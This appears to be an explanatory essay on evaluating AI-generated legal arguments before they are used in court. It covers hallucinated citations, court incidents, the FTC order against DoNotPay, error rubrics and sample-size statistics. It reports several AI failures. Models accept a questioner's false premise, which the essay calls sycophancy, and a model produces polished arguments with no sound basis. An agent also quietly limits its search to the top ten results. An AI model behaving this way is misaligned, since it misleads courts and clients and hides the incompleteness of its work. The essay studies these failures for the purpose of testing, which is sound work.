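# Testing the quality of AI legal arguments before they are used in court

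## What an AI system does when it argues a case, and why courts are a poor place for a first test

A legal argument is a chain of reasoning from facts and legal authority to the result one side wants from a court. Lawyers present arguments in written briefs and aloud at hearings, where judges question them. AI systems built on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now produce both kinds of argument in fluent English. Testing such a system means finding out whether its reasoning is sound before a client or a court relies on it. This includes checking whether the cited cases exist and support the claim, whether the facts match the record, and whether the argument holds up against the other side's reply.

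### A dispute over a rent deposit

An invented case shows the parts of a legal argument. Ana Reyes rents a flat from Peter Cole and pays a deposit of $1,500. She moves out on 31 May. On 11 July, 41 days later, Cole returns $600 and emails her a list of deductions totalling $900 for repainting and a stained carpet. Reyes sues for the $900. The Tenancy Deposits Act, also invented, gives a landlord 30 days from the end of the tenancy to return the deposit or send an itemised list. Under section 12, a landlord who misses that deadline loses the right to deduct.

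The facts of her argument are the dates, the sums and the email, each with a document to prove it. The authority is section 12 and any court decisions on how to read it. The application combines the two to conclude that Cole owes $900 whatever the state of the carpet, because 41 days is more than 30. Answering the other side is the hardest part. Cole will say that Reyes gave him no new address until 20 June and that the 30 days should run from then, which would put his list in time. Reyes replies that he had her email address all along, and she cites an appeal decision, *Harper v. Dunn* (also invented), which held that a landlord who can reach a tenant by email may not wait for a postal address.

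A brief that ended after the arithmetic would read well and contain no false sentence, but it could still lose the case because it would not answer Cole's best point.

A court might go either way on that point, so no answer key exists for Reyes's brief, and a tester has to rely on the judgement of lawyers. In a blind review, the assessors do not know whether a human or an AI system wrote the text, so their opinion of AI does not affect the mark. A rubric is a written list of criteria, with points or levels, that reviewers apply to each text, such as two points for the right deadline and three for dealing with the address. Inter-rater agreement is how much more often independent reviewers give the same text the same assessment than they would by chance. If two lawyers each pass 80 percent of the briefs at random, they will agree on about 68 percent of them (0.8 × 0.8 for a double pass, plus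 0.2 × 0.2 for a double fail), so a raw agreement of 70 percent would be barely better than chance.

### Three uses, with less and less room for checking

An AI system can draft a brief. A lawyer or self-represented litigant (a person without a lawyer) then has days, or at least hours, to check each line before filing it.

At a hearing, the system can supply answers to a person, who passes on the judge's question, reads the reply from a screen or hears it through an earpiece, and says it aloud. A company called DoNotPay proposed this for the US Supreme Court in January 2023. The system can also speak to the court directly. In *Automating oral argument*, a post of July 2025, the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky described how a laptop on the podium could do this with existing tools. Transcription software would turn the judge's question into text, a language model would write an answer, and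 a voice generator would read it aloud. He wants courts to permit both arrangements.

By one estimate, an advocate has two or three seconds to begin an answer, which is too little time to look anything up. When an AI system speaks for itself, no human checks its output before the judges hear it. Good results in drafting therefore don't show that a system can argue in court, since a filed brief may be sound because a lawyer corrected it.

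### How the text comes about, and why it can be fluent and wrong

A language model is a program that takes in some text, calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. This makes it very good at imitating the style of legal briefs, but the process doesn't include looking anything up. If a model working without other tools is asked for authority on late deposit lists, it may produce a plausible case name and year whether or not the case exists.

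Legal products therefore add document search. The system turns the question into search terms, finds matching passages in a collection of statutes and decisions or in the lawyer's own files, and places them in the model's context window, the text the model can use at one time. The model then writes using those passages. Systems that developers call agents repeat the cycle, revising the search as results come in.

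Search makes an AI system less likely to invent sources, but it can still do so. A fabricated citation refers to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. For example, Reyes's brief might rely on *Miller v. Oakes*, a case no court ever decided. An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not say what the argument claims. The brief might cite *Harper v. Dunn* for a rule that late landlords owe double the deposit, when the court in *Harper* dealt only with the deadline. Unsupported citations are harder to catch because a search will find the case, and only someone who reads it will notice the error.

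Ho and Martin wrote *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) after presenting the state of legal AI to federal judges. They cite an evaluation, co-authored by one of them, in which leading legal-research products hallucinated (gave false or unfounded material) between 17 and 33 percent of the time, although the products' makers had promised that document search would eliminate fabricated authorities. Models have improved a good deal since, but when Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's AI survey tool in August 2026 to compare several states' open-meetings laws, it analysed a Pennsylvania statute on municipal pension funding instead of the right act. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, gave a more complete and accurate answer on at least seven of ten states, though it also made mistakes.

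A search can also return too little, and the finished text gives no sign of it. Ho and Martin had an agent review the public comments on a federal agency's decision to rescind its environmental rules. In 18 minutes it worked through a docket of 88,800 comments and wrote a structured memorandum with citations that a reader could check. Ho and Martin did not see that it had taken only the top ten results of each search until they inspected its steps.

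Unikowsky accepts that models invent things but thinks this matters less at oral argument, because advocates are supposed to stay within the briefs and models report fairly accurately on documents in the context window, at least when there are not too many. He gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and key precedents from a Supreme Court case he had argued, asked it the justices' actual questions, and found no hallucinations in the answers. However, he tested only one case and marked the answers himself. His reasoning also overlooks that the question itself can introduce an error. When Ho and Martin repeated the exercise with another case, one question misstated what the Supreme Court had held in a leading national-security precedent, and the model accepted the misstatement and reasoned from it. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to accept what its questioner says, including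 false premises. If the judge in Reyes's case misremembered the deadline as 45 days, a sycophantic system would accept the mistake and concede the case in a polished answer.

Unikowsky also asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, helped his side in a case that had nothing to do with it. Claude resisted at first, then gave three well-organized arguments. This is evidence of what the system can do at speed, as Unikowsky says, but it is equally evidence that the system can produce well-formed reasons when there are no good ones.

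### Two hearings

On 26 March 2025, Jerome Dewald appeared without a lawyer before five judges of a New York appeals court, the Appellate Division's First Department, in a dispute with a former employer. He had asked permission to play a prerecorded video. It showed a youthful man in a shirt and sweater, who began to introduce himself as a self-represented litigant. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels interrupted to ask whether the man was counsel for the case. Dewald said that he had generated the man, who was not a real person. She ordered the video turned off and objected that Dewald had misled the court. He then argued for himself, reading prepared remarks from his phone with frequent pauses, according to Deccan Herald's *Man employs AI avatar in legal appeal, and judge isn't amused*. *A man who used an AI avatar in court* (Neumeister, 2025) reports that Dewald had expected the avatar to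 deliver the argument without his own mumbling and stumbling, and that he later apologised.

Unikowsky has no doubt that the avatar would have done the better job. He may well be right about delivery, but appeal judges mostly want answers to their questions from a hearing, and the avatar was a recording that could not have given any. The panel objected to the lack of disclosure and stopped the video before it reached the argument.

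The other hearing went on much longer. In November 2026, Tom Applewhite appeared in a federal court in East St. Louis, Illinois, for Darren Huffman, who had sued United States Steel, alleging retaliation and failure to accommodate his disability. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel noticed that Applewhite answered almost every question by typing on his phone and then reading from the screen. Some replies took 20 to 30 seconds, according to Raw Story's *'Almost entirely dependent'* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using the phone.

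In her order of 30 November, she wrote that he was "almost entirely dependent" on AI to address the court, and that she saw no sign that he had paused to assess whether the outputs were accurate or whether the arguments served his client (AFP, *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*, The Straits Times). *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) also quotes her remark that he had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI".

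She made no such finding about the content of the answers. IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge* reports that she found no fabricated citations or quotations in Huffman's written submissions, and according to Raw Story, she did not call the spoken answers wrong either. She described Applewhite as capable and imposed no sanction. US Steel won on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, for reasons she said were unrelated to the AI.

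She did change her courtroom rules. Attorneys and self-represented litigants may no longer use AI when presenting an argument or during trial. The rule applies only in her courtroom, and its reported wording does not cover briefs that lawyers draft beforehand. In a closing footnote, she also asked AI agents to remind users that courts generally disapprove of the practice.

Applewhite says his system was closed off from the internet and drew on ten years of his own case records, and that he worked on it up to the night before the hearing so that it would give accurate information. He told Reuters that it makes him a better lawyer and helps workers take on large companies. He may be right, but there is no way to tell from the hearing, because nobody scored the answers against the record or knows what he would have said without the phone.

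### Why a live case teaches little

Suppose Reyes reads her answers from a phone and wins. She might have won because of the system, the plain words of section 12, or the landlord's forgetting to mention the address. No one can rerun the case with Reyes unaided to find out. If she loses, the cause is just as uncertain, and she is short $900. Courts also punish errors that a test would only record. In May 2025, a federal judge in Los Angeles imposed $31,100 in fines and damages on two law firms over a faulty petition drafted with AI. One database lists over 1,800 decisions worldwide that discuss alleged or established hallucinations.

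Unikowsky argues that letting an AI system try oral argument carries little risk because, he reports, appellate lawyers mostly agree that oral argument matters less to the outcome than the briefs do. The premise is fair, but if oral argument seldom changes the outcome, then the outcome tells us little about the quality of the argument, and a court would need a great many hearings to detect any difference. He proposes a pilot in which only self-represented litigants may use AI at oral argument, with an instruction not to cite cases from outside the briefs. As he says, these litigants have the most to gain, but they are also the least able to notice a wrong answer. The proposal also includes no comparison group.

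Other settings offer a comparison, and most of them spare the client:

- Closed cases, which courts have already decided. The tester can run the system on the same papers many times and compare its work with what the lawyers filed, after making sure that the model's training text did not include the result. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the Western District of Texas tried a version with a judge's task. He timed himself on 130 pages of findings and, after releasing his order, had an AI tool draft findings from public court documents. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* quotes his estimate that parties could have had an answer in two months instead of ten, which is a measure of speed and not of quality.
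- Moot courts: practice hearings on a real or invented case, argued before people acting as judges, with no legal effect. Human teams argue the same problem, so the comparison comes ready made.
- Replay tests, which put the questions from a real past hearing to an AI system and compare its answers with the advocate's. Unikowsky's experiment was one. The questions are real, but they followed the human's answers, and the judges cannot react to the system's.
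- Silent running, in which a firm uses the system on real, current matters without filing or relying on its output, and compares that output with what its lawyers did. Nobody yet knows the result, so the model cannot have absorbed it in training.
- Small claims under supervision, where the court and the consequences are real, the sums are modest, and a lawyer checks every line before it goes in. Reyes's $900 would qualify. An error that the lawyer misses would still cost her the money.

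## Deciding what the test must show and how many trials that takes

A tester who has chosen closed cases, a moot court or silent running must still decide, before reading any output, exactly what is being tested, whose work it will be compared with, what counts as quality, which errors fail a brief outright, and how many briefs to test. Anyone who makes these choices after seeing the results can adjust them to suit those results, often without noticing.

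### The unit under test

The test should evaluate whatever produces the words that reach the court, which may be the model alone, the model with a supervising lawyer, or the model with a self-represented litigant. Suppose a model drafts Reyes's brief, and the best paragraph relies on a case that does not exist. The model alone fails. The model with a supervising lawyer passes if the lawyer looks up the case, finds nothing and cuts the paragraph. Reyes, representing herself, has no legal database and no reason to doubt a plausible case name, so she would probably file the draft unchanged, and the model would fail with her too.

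A good result for one unit, such as the model with a reviewing lawyer, is weak evidence about another, such as the model alone. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which deals with when to let AI agents act without approval, points out that if a reviewer has been rejecting the bad cases, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer and not about the agent. A firm can separate the two by keeping every original model draft alongside the version the lawyer would have filed, and counting the serious errors in both. It should also set a time limit for the lawyer's review, because a lawyer who knows she is taking part in a test may spend three hours on a brief that would normally get twenty minutes. The test would then measure a level of supervision that no client will receive.

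Testing the model with self-represented litigants requires participants without legal training, because a lawyer playing a tenant would notice things that a tenant would miss. It also requires someone to play the judge. Above the Law's *You Can Replace Supreme Court Lawyers With AI Now. Honestly, That Tracks*, a commentary on Unikowsky's experiment, observes that a conscientious judge can help a nervous and confused litigant by adjusting the questions to draw out useful answers. A litigant who reads out confident AI answers may lose that help, and scoring the text alone would not measure the loss.

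### The comparison

In an invented example, a tester collects 100 deposit disputes like Reyes's and counts the briefs that properly answer the landlord's point about the missing address. Specialist housing lawyers do so in 95, general practitioners in 72, tenants on their own in 20, and the AI system in 70. The system is far better than tenants on their own, about as good as general practitioners, and clearly worse than specialists. Because all three comparisons are accurate, the tester has to choose one before knowing which makes the system look best.

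The right choice depends on what the client would otherwise have. About 30 million people represent themselves in US state courts each year, according to ABA Journal's *Inside the claims against DoNotPay's Joshua Browder*, and low-income Americans report inadequate help with more than 90 percent of their civil legal problems. For them the realistic alternative is no lawyer. Without one, Reyes might still fill in a court form, and a judge who saw her dates might apply section 12 unprompted. An AI brief that wrongly conceded the address point would leave her worse off than the form.

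A firm that already pays a specialist needs to compare the AI system with that specialist. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) used a similarly demanding comparison. Using the 2023 paper of an Indian Supreme Court advocates' exam, it gave graders two anonymous answer scripts, one by an AI system and one by a top-scoring human candidate, and asked them to mark each question by the exam's standards. A system could score below the top candidate and still outscore most of the candidates who passed.

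### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay made the best-known claim that an AI product could match a lawyer, but according to the US government, the company had never checked whether this was true. Joshua Browder started DoNotPay in 2015, aged 18, as a free chatbot for appealing parking tickets. It grew into a subscription service for tasks ranging from demand letters to divorce settlements, and the company advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer".

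In December 2022, Browder suggested having AI instruct a defendant in traffic court. Under the plan described in Michigan Public's *A robot was scheduled to argue in court* (2023), a person contesting a speeding ticket in California on 22 February would wear smart glasses that recorded the hearing, and a small speaker would dictate replies written by ChatGPT and other text generators. DoNotPay reportedly agreed to cover any fine, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. In early January, Browder offered $1 million to any lawyer or other person with a Supreme Court case who would wear AirPods and repeat exactly what the system said. The offer, as Jarvis quotes it, depended on a formal agreement and on "all rules being followed", and nobody accepted it. Above the Law had suggested that the company first moot an upcoming Supreme Court case, which would have cost little and put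 no client at risk, but it did not.

On 25 January 2023, Browder called off the traffic hearing. He wrote that "State Bar prosecutors" had threatened him and that he would probably go to jail for six months if he went ahead (message reproduced in Fortune, 2023). He declined to say which state bar had threatened him. Recording was another obstacle. The system needed audio of the hearing, but federal courts forbid recording and state courts often do too.

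Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal in Seattle, tested the service. She entered invented disputes, asked for three documents and received one, an undated demand letter for breach of contract. The letter offered a payment plan and included an interest rate that the chatbot had never asked her about and that was lower than the maximum her jurisdiction allowed. Three requests by one sceptical user are weak evidence, but the company then changed its terms to forbid "fake cases" and, she says, revoked her account. The new terms prevented prospective customers from running the easiest test available to them. ABA Journal also reports that Browder claimed in 2016 to have overturned 160,000 tickets out of 250,000. David Colarusso, a lawyer and technologist, looked at London's public statistics, which did not appear to support such numbers. Colarusso says Browder would confirm only that an earlier success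 rate came from a poll of users.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, announced its case against DoNotPay in September 2024. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that DoNotPay did not test whether its law-related features operated like a human lawyer. It says that employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice that most of those features generated, and that the company had not employed or retained attorneys to do so. It also alleges that DoNotPay had not trained any of its technology on a comprehensive and current body of laws and court decisions, or on applying them to facts. According to the complaint, the chatbot asked for very few facts. An assault victim who chose "Sue Now" had to supply only a short phrase about the incident, and received a half-page letter demanding money.

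The FTC's final *Decision and Order* followed in January 2025. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, paid $193,000, and had to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also requires the company to have "competent and reliable evidence" before claiming that a service operates like a human lawyer. It defines this as tests, studies or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have carried out and evaluated the work objectively, and the profession must generally accept such work as yielding accurate and reliable results. The same standard applies to claims about relative performance, so a claim that a service is "better than having no lawyer" would need such evidence too. The company must also keep any test results that contradict a claim for five years after it last makes that claim.

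The order governs the company's claims, and the company may still offer an untested service if it makes no such claims. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for mandatory audits before and after release, but the FTC (2025) declined, saying the evidence requirement was sufficient. The order also sets no sample size or pass mark and does not specify which human lawyer the product has to match. Lawyers have no settled way of measuring argument quality, so it is doubtful that any current test of it would meet the condition of general acceptance.

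### Components of quality

"Quality" is too broad for two reviewers to mark consistently. The table divides it into eight components and lists a failure in Reyes's brief that each would catch. One row uses another invented decision, *Lane v. Pruitt*, in which an appeal court let a landlord wait for a postal address because the tenant's email account had stopped working.

| Component | What a good brief does | How Reyes's brief could fail |
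|---|---|---|
| Real authority | Cites only cases, statutes and quotations that exist | It quotes a sentence that does not appear in *Harper v. Dunn* |
| Supported propositions | Cites each source only for what that source says | It cites section 12 for a right to interest, which the section does not mention |
| Faithful facts | Matches the record and leaves out nothing that changes the picture | It states that Cole never sent a list, though he emailed one on 11 July |
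| Issue coverage | Deals with every issue the court must decide to reach the result | It proves that 41 days passed but never says when the 30 days begin |
| Treatment of adverse authority | Discloses and answers the law on the other side | It omits *Lane v. Pruitt* instead of explaining that Reyes's email worked |
| Valid reasoning | Draws only conclusions that follow from its premises | It argues that because the list was late, the carpet was not stained |
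| Choice of what to argue | Leads with the strongest points and drops those that do harm | It spends three pages on the price of paint, which does not matter if the list was late |
| Persuasiveness | Makes a judge more inclined to grant the request, by honest means | It first mentions the deadline on page six |

Reviewers can check authority, support and facts against documents, and two careful reviewers should usually agree. Choice of argument is the hardest to check, because the reviewer has to work out what a better brief would have argued.

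Published rubrics separate some of these components. *PLawBench* (2026), a set of legal-practice tasks, has graders mark a response's conclusion, statutory basis, facts and reasoning on independent rubrics, so a correct conclusion cannot make up for invented reasoning. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) has lawyers judge whether the answer addresses each issue and whether it reaches the right conclusion on it. A brief that raised the starting date of the 30 days but settled on 20 June would score one for coverage and zero for the conclusion, whereas a single combined mark would hide the error that made Reyes lose.

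*BriefMe* (2025) uses a five-level scale to rate the persuasiveness of summaries of arguments from briefs. The top level requires language that compels agreement without exaggeration, while the middle level is for text that meets the minimum in tone and structure but lacks persuasive force. Reviewers can use such a scale once they have settled the other components. Used alone, it would give a high rating to a well-written brief that relies on an invented case.

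### Serious errors

Some failures matter too much to trade against good marks elsewhere. A serious error is one that could lose the case, mislead the court or expose the filer to sanction, and the tester lists such errors before the test begins. For a system that drafts deposit claims, the list might read:

- a fabricated citation or quotation, anywhere in the brief;
- an unsupported citation on a point that decides the case;
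- a false statement about a date, a sum or a document in the record;
- the omission of binding authority against the client;
- a concession that gives the case away, such as accepting that the 30 days ran from 20 June;
- a request for something the court has no power to grant.

A wrong page number or a clumsy paragraph lowers a brief's ordinary marks but does not go on the list of serious errors. The test counts briefs with at least one serious error, so a brief with three invented cases counts once. For hearings, the list needs additions, most importantly accepting a judge's false premise on a decisive point.

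The definition of failure affects the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counted the same models' failures under three definitions. The narrowest covered only harmful answers, the middle one added answers in which the model failed to refuse, and the broadest added gibberish. One model produced gibberish 6.1 percent of the time, while another produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1 percent of cases, and the ratio between their failure rates changed with the definition. Similarly, a tester who is allowed to decide after the test whether omitting *Lane v. Pruitt* was serious can change how two drafting systems compare.

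### How many clean briefs

Suppose the tester wants to show that fewer than 2 percent of briefs contain a serious error. If the true rate is *p* and the briefs are independent, the chance that *n* briefs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the largest *p* at which a clean run would still turn up 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medicine has used it for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero, and stated it for samples larger than 30.

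For a limit of 2 percent, 3/*n* = 0.02 gives *n* = 150 (149 by the exact formula). After ten briefs without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent, which is the figure *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates for ten clean approvals of an AI agent. If DoNotPay's single traffic hearing had gone ahead without a mistake, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 95 percent.

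The bound is a worst case. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate when a test finds no failures, or about 0.3 percent for 150 briefs. A tester can fairly report both figures, but only the bound supports the claim that the rate is below 2 percent.

Each serious error raises the number of briefs needed to show that the error rate is below the limit. Suppose reviewers find two serious errors in 120 briefs. The observed rate is 1.7 percent, but the bound, which is the largest rate at which two or fewer errors would turn up 5 percent of the time, is 5.2 percent. With no errors it would have been 2.5 percent. The test therefore doesn't show whether the true rate is above or below 2 percent. To get the bound under that limit, the tester needs 236 briefs in all with one serious error, and 313 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026),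 which applies the same exact bound to automated control systems, also finds that the number of trials rises steeply as the observed failure rate nears the limit.

A demanding test also fails some good systems. A system with a true error rate of 1 percent, well within the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of producing 150 clean briefs. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is 86 percent. A tester who expects an occasional error should plan for 313 briefs and allow two with errors. The tester should also plan for the reading time, which is 626 hours for one reviewer at two hours a brief.

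These figures hold only for independent briefs drawn from the kind of work the system will do. Fifteen drafts of each of ten disputes make 150 texts, but if the system misreads the facts of one dispute, it may misread them in all fifteen drafts, so the texts could provide little more evidence than ten trials. One draft of each of 150 different disputes is much better. Repeated drafts can still help find hidden failures, since *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that a prompt with no failures in a few samples may fail in later ones. The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. If the 150 briefs cover five areas of law equally, each area has 30 clean briefs and a bound of about 10 percent.

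Reviewers also miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If reviewers catch only four in five serious errors, 150 apparently clean briefs support an upper limit of 2.5 percent on the serious error rate, and the tester needs nearly 190 to lower it to 2 percent. The supervising lawyer may miss errors too. If 12 of the model's 150 drafts contained a serious error and she caught them all, the supervised unit would have let none through, but that result is compatible with her missing as many as 22 percent of such errors in the long run.

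Whether a 2 percent rate of serious errors is acceptable depends on how many briefs a firm files. At exactly that rate, a firm filing 200 briefs a year should expect four with a serious error, and has a 98 percent chance of at least one. If that is unacceptable, the firm needs a lower limit, and each halving of the limit doubles the number of error-free briefs the test requires.

### Pass marks and averages

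The pass mark has to be written down before the test starts, because a tester who can keep trying will eventually succeed. A system with a true error rate of 2 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 150 briefs without a serious error. If the developer discards each failed batch and starts another, the chance of at least one clean batch in five is 22 percent, and a report on only the clean batch would show no serious errors. The developer can change the system after a failure, but must test the changed system on new briefs and include the failed batches in the report.

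*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, chose its thresholds on one set of cases and fixed them before running the systems on 375 cases it had held back. A tester of legal briefs can do the same by using 30 practice disputes to settle the rubric and the error list, then leaving those disputes out of the final count.

A tester can also plan for stopping early. The protocol for a trial of vein surgery in multiple sclerosis, *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, lists in advance how many serious adverse events should make the investigators consider a halt: two among the first 13 to 27 patients, three among 28 to 44, and so on, with 4 percent as the acceptable maximum. Stopping because a system is failing lets no bad system through, but stopping because it looks good is riskier, since a tester who checks after every brief has many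 chances to stop on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers bounds that remain valid under repeated checking, though they apply to a related quantity, the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. Without such a method, the tester should read all the briefs in the plan before declaring a pass.

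The limit on serious errors needs a pass mark separate from the average. Suppose system A earns 80 marks out of 100 on every brief. System B earns 85 on 96 briefs and zero on the other four, which rely on invented cases. B has the higher average, 81.6, but it leaves four clients facing sanctions. If the rubric instead took off only a few marks for a fabricated citation, those four briefs would barely stand out even in the individual scores. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) similarly criticizes tests that score each answer as simply right or wrong, because they ignore how large an error is.

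*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models with indistinguishable accuracy on standard tests differed substantially in their estimated failure rates, and that a small share of inputs caused most of the failures. In deposit cases, these inputs might be disputes in which the tenant gave two addresses or the tenancy ended twice. A tester who suspects this can add more such disputes but should report their results separately, because the error rate on cases chosen for their difficulty is not the rate a firm would see in its ordinary work.

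## Why winning, high marks and good prose do not prove that an argument is sound

Reading 313 briefs for serious errors takes one reviewer 626 hours, so a tester will look for a quicker measure, such as who won in court, marks from judges, software scores for the writing, or a model's leaderboard rank on legal questions. These are all somewhat related to an argument's quality, but the results can be good for an unsound brief or bad for a sound one.

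### Two good briefs on opposite sides

Two lawyers can argue for opposite results and both do excellent work. In the deposit dispute, Reyes's lawyer relies on *Harper v. Dunn*, where the landlord could reach the tenant by email. Cole's lawyer relies on *Lane v. Pruitt*, where the tenant's email account had stopped working, and argues that a landlord should not have to guess which address a departed tenant still reads. The lawyers disagree about which precedent is closer to the facts of the dispute, and neither brief needs to contain a false statement.

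The court's ruling settles the dispute, but it does not establish whether an argument was sound. Suppose the trial judge rules for Cole and an appeal court reverses. If the ruling determined soundness, Reyes's trial brief would have gone from bad to good without a word changing.

### Wins and losses

A strong argument can lose on bad facts. If Reyes's own email account had failed in June, her lawyer could write the best possible brief, disclose *Lane v. Pruitt*, explain every real difference between the two cases, and still lose. A poor brief can win because the landlord misses the hearing. A brief with a fabricated citation can also win if neither Cole nor the judge looks it up, and a tester who counted only wins would record it as a success.

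Luck of this kind evens out over enough cases, but it takes a great many. Suppose a firm wins 50 percent of its disputes without an AI system and wants to know whether the system raises the rate to 55 percent. It compares two groups of cases, one with the system and one without. The usual standard is a two-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power. If the system makes no difference, the firm will wrongly announce a rise or a fall only 5 percent of the time. If the true rate with the system is 55 percent, the firm has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

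*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two win rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen error rate and power. With 0.50 and 0.55, this gives 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 cases in each group. A rise to 60 percent is easier to detect and takes about 385. A firm that files 200 briefs a year and splits them evenly would need more than 15 years for the smaller rise and nearly four for the larger, and its developer would have replaced the model long before then.

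In a small comparison, chance can make one of two equally good systems look better. If each has a 50 percent chance of winning any case and argues 50 cases, their win rates will differ by ten percentage points or more in 37 percent of such comparisons.

The calculation also assumes that a better brief can affect any case. If the facts decide four in five disputes regardless of the briefs, a system that raised the win rate in the rest from 50 to 60 percent would raise the overall rate by two percentage points. Detecting a rise that small would take about 9,800 cases per group.

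There is a little evidence on how often advocacy changes a judge's mind. *Oral Advocacy Before the United States Supreme Court* (Johnson, Spriggs and Wahlbeck, 2007) cites records that two federal appeal judges kept in 1982 and 1983 of their views before and after oral argument. Judge Myron Bright changed his view in 31 percent of cases and Judge Richard Arnold in 17 percent. These are two judges' own records, they cover only the oral stage, and a changed view need not mean a changed vote. Still, oral argument seems to have left both judges' views much the same in most cases.

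The two groups must also be comparable. If lawyers use the system for routine disputes and write the difficult briefs themselves, the system's win rate will look good for reasons unrelated to its arguments. Assigning cases at random would solve that problem, but someone would still have to file the system's briefs to find out whether they win, and the test is meant to come before filing. When the system is tested on closed cases or in silent running, no court rules on what it wrote.

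### A justice's grades

A judge's mark seems a more direct measure of whether an argument is sound than a win, since the judge assesses the argument itself. The best-known data come from Justice Harry Blackmun, who sat on the US Supreme Court from 1970 to 1994 and graded the lawyers in his notes as they argued.

In *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2006), Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs used Justice Blackmun's grades to test whether lawyers who argued better won more votes. They took a random sample of 539 cases from his years on the Court. Blackmun had used three scales (A to F, then 1 to 100, then 1 to 8), so they converted each grade into its distance from the average on its own scale. They then subtracted the grade of the respondent's lawyer, who defends the lower court's decision, from that of the petitioner's lawyer, who attacks it. Their main control was ideology,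 because justices tend to favour the side closer to their own politics. After they controlled for this and other influences on outcomes, a justice was much more likely to vote for the side whose lawyer had the better grade.

The size of the link is clearest in *Does Quality Matter?* (Corley and Feldman, 2023), a later article in the Journal of Appellate Practice and Process. It analyses 489 of the same cases, with 3,315 votes, and adds controls for the briefs and for whether only one side had an elite lawyer, such as a former Supreme Court clerk. With every variable at its average, the model gives a 62 percent chance that a justice votes for the petitioner. The chance falls to 48 percent if the difference in grades favours the respondent by one standard deviation, and rises to 74 percent if it favours the petitioner by as much. At two standard deviations, the figures are 35 and 83 percent.

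This link is strong, but it does not establish what the grades measured. Johnson and colleagues think the grades can plausibly stand for quality, because they were somewhat related to conventional signs of a credible lawyer and did not simply follow Blackmun's ideology. They also report that his notes overwhelmingly show a concern with substance. But as Corley and Feldman point out, he gave a single grade for both substance and style, and he also noted which law school each lawyer had attended.

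The political scientist Jeffrey Lax liked the original article but doubted that it showed cause and effect. His main worry is that some cases are easier to argue than others. A lawyer with the law and the facts on her side will sound better and collect more votes, even if nothing she says changes anyone's mind. Clients with winnable cases may also attract the best lawyers more easily. The article had answered part of this objection by noting that the Supreme Court takes difficult cases, in which neither side clearly has the better position. Lax replies that even in difficult cases, one result is usually more likely than the other.

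The later analysis gives him some support. In Corley and Feldman's model, a typical difference between cases that none of the variables explain shifts the odds of a vote, on a logarithmic scale, nearly five times as much as a one-standard-deviation advantage in oral argument. Some of that difference may come from good advocacy that Blackmun's grades missed, but much of it probably comes from the facts and the law.

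Lax also considers whether a grade partly records how far the argument had moved Blackmun himself. He thinks this would make the measured effect of argument too small, because a persuasive speech would get an exaggerated grade, and it would then seem to take a better argument to produce the same response. That seems right if Blackmun came to the hearing with an open mind. But if he already favoured one side after reading the briefs, he may have graded its lawyer generously, and colleagues who had read the same briefs may have leaned the same way. The measured effect would then be too large. Controlling for ideology does not remove this problem, because it accounts for a justice's general politics but not the justice's view of a particular case.

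This matters more to a tester than it did to Lax, who was asking whether argument affects votes. A tester wants to know whether the argument is sound, and a mark that rises with the judge's agreement cannot show that. Marks in moot competitions have a similar problem.

Comparing two briefs for the same side of the same dispute avoids much of this problem, because the facts and law are the same for both. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used pairs of this kind, but its two law graduates agreed on the more persuasive argument in only 100 of 180 pairs, about ten more than expected by chance.

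### Writing scores and citation counts

Corley and Feldman were mainly interested in the briefs. They expected the side with the better brief to win more votes, because several justices had told an interviewer that good writing matters to them. Chief Justice John Roberts said that bad writing leaves a reader with little confidence in the substance, and Justice Samuel Alito saw a clear relationship between clear writing and clear thinking.

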